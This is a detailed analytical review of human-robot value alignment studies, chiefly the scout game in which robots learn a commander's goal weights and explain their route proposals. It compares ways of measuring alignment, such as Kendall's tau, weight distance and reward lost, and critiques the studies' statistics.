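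Bayesian Delegation is the closest of these to the scouts' policy, since it also acts on its best current guess, and it did worst. The scouts' policy may still suit their own game, because a scout shows the commander its route before it moves, and she can refuse it. The kitchen robot carried out its guess at once, so a mistaken guess could put the tomato in the wrong container. The information-seeking robot also did poorly, which gives some support to Yuan and colleagues' decision not to ask the most informative question, though for a different reason. They worried about losing the person's trust, whereas this robot wasted effort fetching ingredients the meal didn't need.

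The differences in the table are large, but they come from simulated people who followed valid sequences of steps for their recipe and never made a mistake. Ghose and colleagues also tested a physical robot, but with only two meals and one of the researchers as the partner. Their method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. It requires a complete list of possible goals and the ways someone might pursue each one, and it assumes that the person doesn't change goals along the way. Identifying one recipe out of 30 is also a different problem from finding four weights that could take any value.

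On the other hand, the method doesn't need the person to teach. People reveal what they are cooking by cooking it, so the robot avoids the assumption that caused trouble for Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot. The method even worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker herded a second robot, controlled by a researcher, towards places where its next turn would reveal its route. The seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get closer took 24 longer.

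Ghose and colleagues did not measure what the person thought the robot believed, and their method could make the robot's beliefs harder for the person to judge. A robot that fetches a spoon because many recipes need one gives its partner little idea of which meal it expects. A scout's proposal at least shows which plan it currently rates highest. In the hide-and-seek game, the seeker stays out of sight at the critical moment because a hider who noticed the seeker would change course.

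## How the person infers the robot's values from proposals and explanations

A proposal shows the commander which plan the scouts currently rate highest, but she has to infer the weights they used to rate it. In two of the game's three versions, she also has a written explanation to help her.

### One route, many sets of weights

In the earlier example, a quick route scores 8 for time and 1 for devices, and a slower route scores 3 and 5. The quick route scores five points more on time and four fewer on devices, so the scouts prefer it whenever their weight on time is more than four fifths of their weight on devices. Very different weights meet that condition. The last two columns below show the score of each route, leaving out exploration and resources, on which the routes are equal.

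| Time | Devices | Exploration | Resources | Quick route | Slower route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 4.90 | 2.30 |
| 40 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 3.65 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the scouts' starting point, with equal weight on each goal, and the second shows what the commander thought they believed after seeing three quick routes. Scouts with the third set care more about devices than time, and scouts with the fourth care about little except exploration. Scouts with any of these sets would propose the quick route, so the commander can't even tell from that proposal which goal they put first.

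Further proposals narrow the range. If the scouts later propose a detour to a circuit that loses 2 points on time and gains 3 on devices, their weight on time must be less than one and a half times their weight on devices. This rules out the second set of weights but leaves the other three. But the scouts revise their weights after each answer, so the two proposals may come from different estimates, and the commander can't combine the evidence as she could if the weights were fixed.

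She also sees only the plan the scouts chose. To learn much from it, she has to imagine the routes they rejected and guess how those would have turned out on tiles nobody has uncovered yet.

### Learning a car's priorities from its driving

Huang and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their simulated self-driving car. On an empty road, the car stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive. But if it speeds up and cuts in front of another car, a viewer can tell that it gives more weight to efficiency than to keeping its distance. The researchers therefore had a program choose which drives to show people from among 21,216 situations involving one other car on a three-lane road.

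To choose well, the program needed a model of how viewers learn. The exact model assumes that a viewer rules out every set of weights for which a different drive would have been better than the one she saw. Under this model, a single drive was enough to identify the weights, because every other set the researchers considered would have produced a slightly different path. People can't detect such small differences, so the researchers also tried five approximate models. In the most successful one, the viewer still considers a set of weights possible if it would have produced a path physically close to the one she saw.

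The researchers recruited 191 people online for the main experiment and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations, picked the car's likely path from four options in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score for each situation was their confidence rating, made negative if they chose wrong. People who saw the best approximate model's examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single drive, but not significantly higher than another group who saw eight randomly selected drives.

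The researchers then noticed that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it always to merge in front. These people did worse on merges behind a car than people who had seen no merging at all. In a follow-up, the researchers made sure the program's examples covered every manoeuvre. People who saw these examples did better than the random-drive group, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049, where 0.05 is the usual limit). This is weak evidence that choosing the examples helps, because the researchers had selected the best of five models after seeing the scores and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

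The same error could easily occur in the scout game, because the scouts never give an example of what they would do elsewhere. A commander who sees three routes bypass the circuits may conclude that the scouts would bypass any circuit.

The car used a general model of viewers, so the experiment did not measure a robot's inferences about the individual watching. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) partly fills this gap with a robot that keeps several guesses about what the person thinks its reward function is. The robot updates these guesses after each demonstration, tests the person, and chooses further demonstrations to correct her mistakes. But it estimates only her beliefs about the robot and learns nothing about her own priorities.

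### What the explanations add

In Yuan and colleagues' sample sentences, the proposal alone, "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory", gives the person no information beyond the line on the map. The brief explanation adds that the route is "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time".

The brief sentence describes the route, but a player could easily think it describes the scouts' priorities. Scouts with even weights may propose a quick route, and if speed is its main advantage, they will tell the player that it is among the best for saving time. A player who already thought the scouts cared mainly about speed would probably take this as confirmation.

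In the full explanation, the scout also "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection". The scouts evidently value the time saved more than what they lose. The commander still gets no percentages, but she no longer has to imagine the alternatives herself. When the panel also describes how the scouts' estimate of her values is changing, it comes close to giving her the answers to the slider questions. If players with full explanations answered those questions better, they may partly have been reporting what they had read.

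In the sample sentences, the scouts never tell the player how sure they are. They keep no record of their uncertainty, so they can't name the goal they are least sure about. The robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does name that goal before asking for demonstrations.

### How the program chooses its wording

The program that writes the explanations fills templates with content from the scouts' planner. This content includes the scouts' observations, the current state of the game and the scouts' estimate of the commander's values. The templates vary in attributes such as whether they mention a target and whether they are counterfactual, meaning that they refer to what would happen otherwise.

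The program has to work out which kinds of explanation suit a particular player, and her preferences may change during the game. For example, she might want to hear about alternatives in the early rounds and find them tiresome later. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a hidden Markov model, a standard method for tracking something that changes from step to step and can't be observed directly. After each round, the player rates her satisfaction, and the program uses the rating to update its estimate of what she finds helpful. It then selects the template that seems to fit best.

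One attribute marks a shortened form of something the scouts have already said. A scout that has explained several times that its route saves time might say "Faster again" (an invented example). These short forms save the player from reading the same full sentence every round. Yuan and colleagues took the idea from research on apes. Some chimpanzees start play by raising an arm as if to hit their partner. At first the raised arm is only the start of the blow, but over repeated encounters it becomes a signal that both animals understand. The comparison is fairly loose, because the researchers wrote the short forms in advance, rather than letting the player and the scouts develop them together.

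The ratings don't reliably show how well a player understands the scouts. The question covered the latest proposals as well as the explanations, so a low rating could mean that she disliked the route. She could also be satisfied with an explanation that gave her the wrong idea of the scouts' priorities. Her slider answers would have revealed the mistake, but the program never received them. The article also doesn't report a group that saw explanations in a fixed form, so we can't tell whether adapting the wording helped.

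In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an article from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), project supervisor Yixin Zhu contrasts the scout game with most other systems in the same American research programme. He describes those systems as having a passive machine and an active user, because people had to inspect the machine to understand it and their conclusions did not affect its later decisions. In the scout game, the player's answers change both the scouts' plans and the form of their explanations.

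### Explaining when the person seems to have gone wrong

An explanation can also address a specific misunderstanding. Gao, Gong and colleagues tried this in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020), using a cooking game in which a person and a simulated robot made apple juice. They had to take apples from a box, slice them, put three slices in a juicer and serve the juice. Gao, a joint first author of this paper and the scout paper, later presented the two games as chapters of one dissertation.

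The cooking robot calculates the fastest way to divide the work. It then watches the person's movements and compares them with those it would expect under different plans. If it becomes too unlikely that she is following the robot's plan, the robot explains what it is doing and what she is supposed to be doing, and shows pictures of the ingredients before and after the next step. If she carries on in her own way, the robot works out a new plan around what she has done.

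Each time the robot explains a plan, it raises its estimate of the probability that the person has that plan in mind. The researchers set the size of this increase by hand, so it reflects an assumption about how much people take in from an explanation.

The researchers recruited 29 students and divided them into three groups. One group received explanations when the robot detected a mismatch between the plans, another received them after 9.3 seconds without any action, and the control group received none. Each team had to complete two orders of juice. The researchers recorded how long each order took and asked participants how helpful the robot was and how efficiently the team had worked.

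Participants who received explanations triggered by a mismatch rated the robot as significantly more helpful, and the team as more efficient, than either of the other groups did. The evidence that the explanations saved time is much weaker. For the first order, the groups did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.152), but Gao and colleagues report that the mismatch group was significantly faster than the control group (*p* = 0.044), using a Tukey test, which corrects for comparing several pairs of groups. These results are inconsistent, because a Tukey test should give every pair a *p*-value above 0.10 given the overall result. By the second order, when everyone had practised, there was no sign of a difference.

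The groups were also very small. The researchers excluded two people in the control group who got completely lost and never finished, which left 7 people in that group and 10 in each of the others. Those two would presumably have been the slowest, so excluding them may have made the explanations look less useful than they were.

The experiment did not measure how accurately the person and the robot inferred each other's plans. The robot continually estimated the person's plan, but the researchers didn't check those estimates against what she intended, and they didn't ask her what she thought the robot was planning. A team might have been faster because the person understood the robot better, or because she just followed instructions.

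The person in the cooking game also had no private information for the robot to learn. Both players wanted to finish the orders quickly, and the researchers treated the robot's plan as correct, so they counted any disagreement as the person's mistake. They wrote that they wanted to move on to more balanced settings, in which each side would have something to tell the other. In the scout game, the commander also has private information, so when she and the scouts disagree, the scouts may need correcting.

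### Asking what the scouts believe

In the scout experiment, the robots act on their estimate of the player's values. Every second round, the player reports directly what she thinks that estimate is by setting four linked sliders. At the start of a game, the correct answer is 25 per cent for every goal, even if her actual value for devices, shown on her own panel, is 60 per cent.

Players could easily misread the question and enter their own assigned values instead of the scouts' current estimate of them, and this would be hard to spot in the results. Suppose a player's panel gives devices 60 per cent, and she enters that figure every time. When the scouts' estimate is 25 per cent, her answer is 35 points too high. If the scouts later raise their estimate to 50 per cent, her answer is only 10 points too high. It would look as if she had learned a lot about the scouts, when her error shrank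 only because their estimate changed. Researchers could check for this by testing whether players' answers follow the scouts' changing estimate or stay close to the assigned values.

Huang and colleagues tested whether people could predict what the car would do, rather than asking them for numbers. They argued that someone can understand a robot's trade-offs without being able to write down its reward function. More recent studies also use prediction. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants see a simulated warehouse robot describe its plan one step at a time and try to predict the rest. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people watch a robot's movements and then predict its path in new surroundings. The researchers also have one group type out its reasoning, to test whether this helps people learn.

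When people are asked to predict a robot's choices, they don't have to turn an impression into percentages, but their predictions can hide large errors about its values. Four people who each attributed a different set of weights from the earlier table to the scouts would all correctly predict the quick route. The sliders would show how much they disagreed, if each person could put their impression into numbers. A player might also set the sliders badly and still have a good sense of where the scouts will go next, but the scout game never asked players to predict a route.

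## How agreement between two sets of values is scored

Yuan and colleagues measured each of the two gaps in the scout experiment by ranking the four goals by weight in both sets of values and calculating how well the rankings agreed. Their score, Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of the goals, so it can be perfect even if the weights are far apart, and poor if tiny differences in weight change the order.

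### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Four goals make six pairs. If both rankings put the same member of a pair higher, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, and no ties, the score is:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / 6

Suppose the commander's true values are 60 for devices, 20 for time, 15 for exploration and 5 for resources, and the scouts estimate them at 35, 20, 30 and 15. The scouts wrongly rank exploration above time but order the other five pairs correctly, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

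Without ties, only seven scores are possible:

| Pairs in the right order | Tau | Orders with this score, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 5 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

Scouts who ranked the goals at random would get half the pairs right on average, for a tau of zero. But they would score 0.33 or better in 9 games out of 24, so one good score is weak evidence that the scouts learned anything. An average over many games varies much less. With 45 games, the size of each group in the experiment, random rankings would usually average within about 0.15 of zero.

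If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + *τ*) / 2. Yuan and colleagues report a tau of 0.2 for the scouts in the proposal-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Without ties, those values correspond to 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Out of six pairs, that is 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 pairs. A single scout can't have a fraction of a pair in the right order, so the reported taus are presumably group averages.

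The article also reports that the scouts in all three groups were "correctly ranking at least 60% of goals' importance" early in the game. The figure probably comes from the same conversion and so refers to pairs of goals, since 60 per cent of four goals would be 2.4. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

### What the order leaves out

Two invented cases show how far tau can depart from the weights:

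| Goal | Case A: true | Case A: estimate | Case B: true | Case B: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate devices | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Save time | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Explore the map | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Collect resources | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| **Tau** | | **1** | | **0** |

In case A, the scouts get a perfect score because they have every pair in the right order. Yet their weights have hardly moved from the starting value of 0.25 and don't reflect that the commander cares about devices far more than anything else. In case B, the scouts have the devices weight exactly right and the others within two percentage points. But they have reversed the order of the three minor goals, and those three wrong pairs cancel the three right ones.

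Tau also weights every pair equally. If the scouts in case A had the right four numbers but swapped those for devices and time, they would score 0.67. They would get the same score for swapping exploration and resources, which would matter much less on most missions.

These problems are worse when the score measures the player's understanding of the scouts. Early in the game, the scouts' weights are close together, so a player can be nearly right about all of them and still have the order wrong. In the earlier example, the scouts' weights after one refusal were 0.29 for devices, 0.28 for resources, 0.24 for exploration and 0.19 for time. A player who left all four sliders at 25 per cent would be wrong by at most six points, but she would have no pairs in the right order, so she could not score above zero. A player who entered 70, 20, 7 and 3 would score 1 despite overstating the devices weight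 by 41 points.

Tau wouldn't show whether a player had made the misreading described earlier and entered her own assigned values on the sliders. If she had, her score would equal the scouts' score at that moment, because both scores would compare the same two sets of weights.

### When goals tie

If the commander values two goals equally, neither order is right. One version of Kendall's tau, called tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but still divides by six. Another, tau-b, adjusts the divisor:

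*τ*_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((6 − *T*₁)(6 − *T*₂))

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. Without ties, the two versions give the same score. With ties in the true values, an estimate that has four different weights can't reach 1 on either version:

| True values | Tied pairs | Highest tau-a | Highest tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different weights | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
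| Two equal weights, two different ones | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Two pairs of equal weights | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Three equal weights, one different | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

After a few answers, the scouts will nearly always have four different weights, because their learning rule adjusts each weight by a different amount. They can therefore learn everything there is to know about the order and still score below 1.

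Ties occurred in the experiment, because two of the seven assigned sets have two equally important goals. The other five sets may also contain ties. Four of them have one dominant goal, and if the other three goals have equal weights, the scouts' score can't exceed 0.50 on tau-a or 0.71 on tau-b. The same limits apply to the fifth, which values everything except resources, if its other three weights are equal. The article doesn't give the percentage weights or name the version of tau, and Gao describes the calculation in the same terms.

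This uncertainty changes the meaning of the reported scores. If three goals tie, only three pairs have a right order, and the scouts' share of those pairs depends on the version:

| Reported tau | No ties | Three goals tie, tau-a | Three goals tie, tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 85% |

A score of 0.5 could thus mean that the scouts got three quarters of the pairs right or that they made no mistakes. Their actual accuracy was probably somewhere in between, because the seven sets don't all have the same pattern of ties. Comparisons between the groups are more reliable than the absolute scores. The researchers assigned the sets at random, so ties should lower the scores by similar amounts in all three groups.

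The scouts start with a weight of 25 per cent on every goal, so all six pairs of goals tie. Tau-a is then zero, but tau-b is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless tested whether the scouts' scores rose between the start and the end of the game, and their test has 44 degrees of freedom in each group. A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs of scores, so all 45 games in each group had a starting score.

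They could have got those scores by using tau-a, by replacing the undefined value with zero, or by taking the first score after the commander had given some feedback. A more serious problem would arise if the ranking step gave tied goals different ranks according to their order in the program's list. If time came first in that list, and the commander valued time most and the other three goals equally, her ranking and the scouts' would both follow the list, and the scouts would score a perfect 1 before she had given any feedback. The archived data should allow other researchers to recalculate the scores with a stated rule for ties.

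Some of the players' scores are missing too. The test of whether players' guesses improved covers all 45 people in the brief-explanation group but only 39 in the proposal-only group and 40 in the full-explanation group. The article doesn't explain why. Some scores may be missing because players left the four sliders equal, in which case tau-b can't be calculated, or because they didn't answer some questions.

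### Distance between the weights

A more direct approach is to measure how far apart the weights are. One simple way is to add up the absolute differences on the four goals and halve the total. The result is the amount of weight the scouts have put on the wrong goals. It is 42 percentage points in case A and 2 in case B, which fits how far apart the weights look.

Researchers more often use the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. This is about 0.49 in case A and 0.03 in case B. In case A, the scouts started at a distance of 0.52, so they had closed only about 7 per cent of the gap to the true values when tau reached its maximum.

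In the earlier experiment, people taught a learner the values of squares on a map. Yuan scored how much closer the learner's reward weights came to the true ones, measured by straight-line distance, and also scored how much reward the learner collected. The scout experiment could also have used distance, since the true values and the estimates were both percentages.

Distance can mislead too, because it counts a ten-point error the same on every goal. If a map contains no gold, the weight on resources can't affect any choice of route, but an error in it still increases the distance. Distance also depends on the units of the features. If the scouts counted time in seconds instead of minutes, the same preference would need a weight on time one sixtieth as large relative to the others, and the distances would change even though nobody's priorities had.

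### Probability on the true values

Some robots keep a probability for each set of values they consider possible, instead of a single estimate. Researchers can score such a robot by the probability it gives to the true set. If the scouts had known the seven sets in advance and initially considered them equally likely, their score would have started at one in seven, about 14 per cent, and ideally risen towards 100 per cent.

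This measure shows whether a robot that guessed correctly was also confident in its guess. Two robots might have the same best guess, but if one is 95 per cent sure of it and the other 40 per cent, only the second has much reason to ask another question. The measure can't be applied to the scouts because they keep only an average.

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), a robot advises a person who is searching a town for threats and has to balance a soldier's health against time. The robot maintains a probability distribution over the person's weight on health and treats the rest as the weight on time. But when a weight can take any value, the probability of one exact value is zero, so a researcher would have to choose a range around the true weight and measure the probability within it.

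A robot can also score low and still act well. If its list contained both sets of weights from case B, it might never be able to tell them apart. It would then give each a probability of 50 per cent but choose good routes almost every time.

### Reward lost by acting on the estimate

The practical cost of a wrong estimate is the reward the robot loses by acting on it. To calculate this loss, researchers find the best plan under the true values and the plan the robot would choose under its estimate. They score both plans with the true values and take the difference:

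loss = *θ*\* · *f*(best plan) − *θ*\* · *f*(chosen plan)

The earlier choice between a quick route (8 for time, 1 for devices) and a slower one (3 for time, 5 for devices) illustrates this. In case A, the scouts rate the quick route at 2.36 and the slower one at 2.18, so they choose the quick one. Under the commander's true values, the quick route is worth only 1.90 and the slower one 3.95. The scouts lose 2.05 points, more than half of what was available, even though tau is perfect. In case B, tau is zero, but they lose nothing because they choose the slower route, which is also the commander's best option.

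The loss depends on which routes are available. If one route were better than the others on all four goals, scouts with any positive weights would choose it and have zero loss, even if they had learned nothing about the commander's values. Researchers therefore need to test an estimate on many maps, or on maps like the ones the robot will face.

The scout game calculates an overall score using the player's assigned percentages, but this score doesn't measure reward lost. A team can score badly because the map has little gold, or because the best plan was not on the scouts' shortlist. Comparing the chosen plan with the best one on the same map removes the effect of a poor map. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work, so their tau scores don't show that scouts with better estimates ran better missions.

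Total reward can also hide rare but serious mistakes. In its experiments with human data, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) therefore measures both the average reward and the number of immoral actions the agent takes. A scout team might similarly lose few points over a whole mission but fail to inspect the only real bomb.

### Behaviour on test cases

In later work, Sanneman and Shah studied metrics for reward alignment and found two underlying factors. Feature alignment is agreement about how much each feature matters, and policy alignment is agreement about which action to take in each situation. Tau and distance fall under feature alignment, while tests of behaviour fall under policy alignment. In Case A, the scouts agree with the commander about the order of the goals but choose the wrong route, so a good result on one factor doesn't guarantee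 a good result on the other.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) defines agreement in behaviour strictly. A robot is exactly aligned with a person, in a given environment, if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's. Checking only that the person's best policy is optimal for the robot would not be enough. A robot that gave every outcome a reward of zero would pass that check, because every policy is optimal under its reward function, but it might do anything.

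Under this definition, scouts can be aligned with a commander whose weights differ from theirs. If the only choice is between the quick route and the slower one, a commander who prefers the slower route is exactly aligned with any scouts who put less than four fifths as much weight on time as on devices. Each further choice between routes can rule out more sets of weights. The acceptable sets form a region with flat sides, and a robot's weights can be anywhere inside it. The drawback is that the test is all or nothing, so scouts who choose a route that is worse by a hundredth of a point fail it just as scouts who walk past a bomb do.

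Bhat and colleagues argue that matching the reward functions is enough, without such a "driver's test", when the person and the robot choose from the same actions. This is the case in their own task, where both decide whether to send in an armoured robot. They argue that the test is necessary when the two do separate jobs. In the scout game, the commander answers proposals and the scouts move, so the scouts' choices would still need testing even if the weights matched perfectly.

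Researchers can also test a reward function when nobody knows the true weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of possible behaviours with the ranking a reward function implies. Each behaviour is a distribution of trajectories, because the same policy can lead to different outcomes. The coefficient doesn't change under potential-based shaping, a standard adjustment to the reward function that leaves the best policies the same. In the scout game, a player could rank ten sample routes, which would give 45 pairs to compare instead of six. The comparison would show that the scouts in case A have the quick and slower routes in the wrong order, an error that wouldn't show up in a ranking of the goals.

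Counting how often a person follows the robot's advice mixes agreement with trust, though it seems simpler. Bhat and colleagues recorded this count along with ratings of trust. In their model, the person follows a recommendation with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, where *t* is her trust and *q* is the probability that she would choose the same action herself. If her trust is 0.8 and she would choose that action only 30 per cent of the time, she follows the advice 86 per cent of the time. A person could therefore follow the robot's advice often even if it had misjudged her priorities.

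### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what the researchers want to know about an estimate:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Are the goals in the right order? | Kendall's tau |
| How close are the percentages? | Distance between weights |
| How sure is the robot of the right answer? | Probability on the true values |
| How much does the error cost on these missions? | Reward lost |
| Would the robot make the right choices in other situations? | Behaviour on test cases |

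The player's slider answers are also enough to answer the first two questions about her estimate of the scouts. To answer the last one, she would have to predict the scouts' next routes, much as people predicted the car's path in the study by Huang and colleagues. How much her error hurts the team is harder to measure, because she never moves a scout herself. It does harm only if it leads her to accept or reject the wrong routes, so researchers would have to replay the same proposals with the answers she would have given had she known the scouts' weights.

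## What the scout experiment found and whether the estimates converged

In all three groups, the scouts ranked the commander's goals more accurately by the end of the game, and they did much better when they explained their proposals. Explanations also helped players work out what the scouts believed. Players who saw only the routes did not improve at this. Yuan and colleagues describe both sets of estimates as converging, but their evidence is that average scores levelled off, in the scouts' case well short of 1.

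### How well the scouts learned

The table shows the scouts' average tau in each group and the results of tests for whether each side's score rose during the game. In these tests, *t* is the average change divided by its standard error, so a larger *t* is stronger evidence of a real change.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' average tau | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
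| Scouts' change, start to end | *t*(44) = 2.85, *p* = 0.007 | *t*(44) = 10.15, *p* < 0.001 | *t*(44) = 11.45, *p* < 0.001 |
| Players' change, start to end | *t*(38) = 0.29, *p* = 0.776 | *t*(44) = 3.27, *p* = 0.002 | *t*(39) = 2.81, *p* = 0.007 |

The article doesn't say which point in the game the averages describe, but it is presumably the end.

The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game. Yuan and colleagues compared them at four points using an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ more than chance would explain. The test statistic, *F*(2,132), was 19.09 at 25 per cent of the game, 14.20 at 50 per cent, 11.96 at 75 per cent and 11.62 at the end, with *p* below 0.001 each time. These values imply that the version of the screen accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in scores at the first point and 15 per cent at the last. The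 rest came from sources such as the players themselves and the values they had to act on.

The article reports no difference between the scouts' scores with brief and full explanations. The dissertations by Yuan and Gao are more careful and report no significant difference. Neither the article nor the dissertations describe the test, and the two averages differ by 0.1. The averages and the final *F* value suggest that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 45 games in each group, the data would then be consistent with a true advantage for full explanations of between about zero and 0.2. The scouts may well have learned a little more with full explanations, but the experiment was too small to tell.

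### How explaining to the person helped the robot

The scouts used the same learning rule in every group, so players who read explanations must have given the scouts more useful answers. An explanation could help a player judge the current route, or show her what the scouts had got wrong so that she could correct it.

If the explanation mentions that a route is among the best for saving time, a commander who cares mostly about devices has a better reason to refuse it. The scouts learn her values much faster when fewer of her answers are mistaken. Suppose they think she is equally likely to accept or refuse a route, so that either answer would move their estimate by the same amount, but in opposite directions. If 60 per cent of her answers fit her values, the other 40 per cent undo most of the progress, and the estimate moves only a fifth as far as it would if she were always right. If 80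 per cent fit, it moves three fifths as far, which is three times the progress from the same number of answers.

Yuan and colleagues emphasize the other possibility, that explanations help the player understand the scouts' current estimate, so she responds better and the estimate improves. The timing doesn't fit this account very well. Scouts that gave explanations were already ahead at 25 per cent of the game, but Yuan and colleagues report no difference in how well players read the scouts until 50 per cent. Players given brief explanations didn't become significantly better at this than the proposal-only group until the end of the game. This evidence is only suggestive, because players had set the sliders about twice by the 25 per cent mark, and so few answers could easily hide an early difference.

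Players who got full explanations understood the scouts better than those who got brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Players were already following three scouts and a map, so they may have had no attention left for the extra detail. They may also not have needed it, because each round has only eight possible combinations of answers, and a player may be able to find the best one with a limited understanding of what the scouts believe.

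I find the second reason more convincing because it follows from the rules of the game. A commander might know that the scouts' estimate gives devices 35 points too few, but she can only accept or refuse a route, and she would often give the same answer if the shortfall were 15 points. If so, full explanations might help the scouts more in a game where players could say how far off the estimate was, but the experiment didn't include such a version.

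### How well players read the scouts

The groups differed significantly in how accurately players ranked the scouts' current weights at 50 per cent of the game (*F*(2,132) = 7.63, *p* = 0.001), at 75 per cent (*F*(2,132) = 8.34, *p* < 0.001) and at the end (*F*(2,128) = 10.54, *p* < 0.001). Comparing two groups at a time gives these results:

| Comparison | 50% of the game | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|
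| Full better than proposal only | *t* = 4.29, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 4.51, *p* < 0.001 | *t* = 5.09, *p* < 0.001 |
| Full better than brief | *t* = 2.39, *p* = 0.019 | *t* = 2.22, *p* = 0.030 | *t* = 2.20, *p* = 0.031 |
| Brief better than proposal only | not reported as significant | not reported as significant | *t* = 2.27, *p* = 0.026 |

By the end, players with full explanations were about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the proposal-only group, a large effect, and about half a standard deviation ahead of the brief-explanation group.

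The smaller differences are also less certain. Yuan and colleagues don't mention correcting for their comparisons of three pairs of groups. The strict Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for each comparison from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the differences between full explanations and none would pass. Under the more lenient practice of comparing pairs only after finding a significant overall difference, the others would pass too. Full explanations therefore probably do have an advantage over brief ones, but a second experiment is needed more for this result than for their advantage over no explanations.

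Yuan and colleagues conclude from the proposal-only group's lack of progress that interaction alone isn't enough, and that some misconceptions will persist however long it continues unless the robot explains itself. The result fits the earlier point that many different sets of weights can lead to the same route. But these players had only about 15 rounds, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned from working with the same scouts for a month.

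### Trust and the success of the mission

The explanations made no significant difference to players' ratings of trust, according to the article, which gives no averages or test statistics for them.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that players in every group had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached the far corner and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. They add that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that one short game may not change how people see its social intelligence. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) lends some support to the idea that low stakes mattered, since its simulations linked alignment to higher trust only when the task was risky. If players had little reason to distrust the scouts, trust ratings should be high in all three groups. Middling ratings in all three would point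 to some other cause, such as questions too coarse to detect a change.

Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better estimates led to better missions, and left that to future work. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* points out that most research on robots and human values assumes that alignment is beneficial. In a team, the person's values may not be the best ones for the task. The scout game avoids that problem by scoring every mission by the commander's weights, but a robot that knows the weights better could still fail to find a better route.

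### Levelling off and reaching the true values

Yuan and colleagues say that the scouts' alignment score converged 25 per cent of the way through the game, and that the players' score converged at 50 per cent with full explanations and at 75 per cent with brief ones. They don't define when a score counts as converged, and they report no test of whether the scores changed after these points.

In a typical game of 16 rounds, 25 per cent is four rounds, or twelve yes-or-no answers. That might be enough for the scouts to learn a rough ranking of the goals. Four goals have 24 possible orders, and five perfectly informative answers would be enough to identify the right one, though real answers are much less informative. For the players, 50 and 75 per cent are rounds 8 and 12. They set the sliders every second round, so the reported difference in speed between full and brief explanations is about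 two slider answers.

"Convergence" could mean two things here. An estimate has settled if it has stopped changing. It has reached the true values if it is close to them and stays there. Using *θ*ₜ for the scouts' weights after round *t* and *θ*\* for the commander's true values, and choosing some small margin *ε*, the two conditions are:

- settled: the distance between *θ*ₜ and *θ*ₛ is below *ε* for all rounds *s* and *t* after some point
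- reached the true values: the distance between *θ*ₜ and *θ*\* is below *ε* for all rounds *t* after some point

An estimate that stays within 5 points of the true values can't move by more than 10 points, so estimates that reach the true values have also settled to within that range. But estimates can also settle without the scouts learning anything, as they would have if the scouts had never changed their starting weights of 25 per cent.

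A player's estimate of the scouts' weights could be accurate in every round without ever settling, as long as it changed when the weights did. If it settled while the scouts were still learning, it would become less accurate.

The article uses both meanings. Its introductory diagram shows the three sets of values moving closer together until all match the commander's true values. The discussion describes the scouts' estimate as converging to the true values and the player's as converging to the scouts'. But the claims about 25, 50 and 75 per cent refer to the points where average scores levelled off. In its account for the public, BIGAI goes further and says that the robot had aligned with the user's value function by 25 per cent of the game and that users could perceive the robot's values accurately about halfway through.

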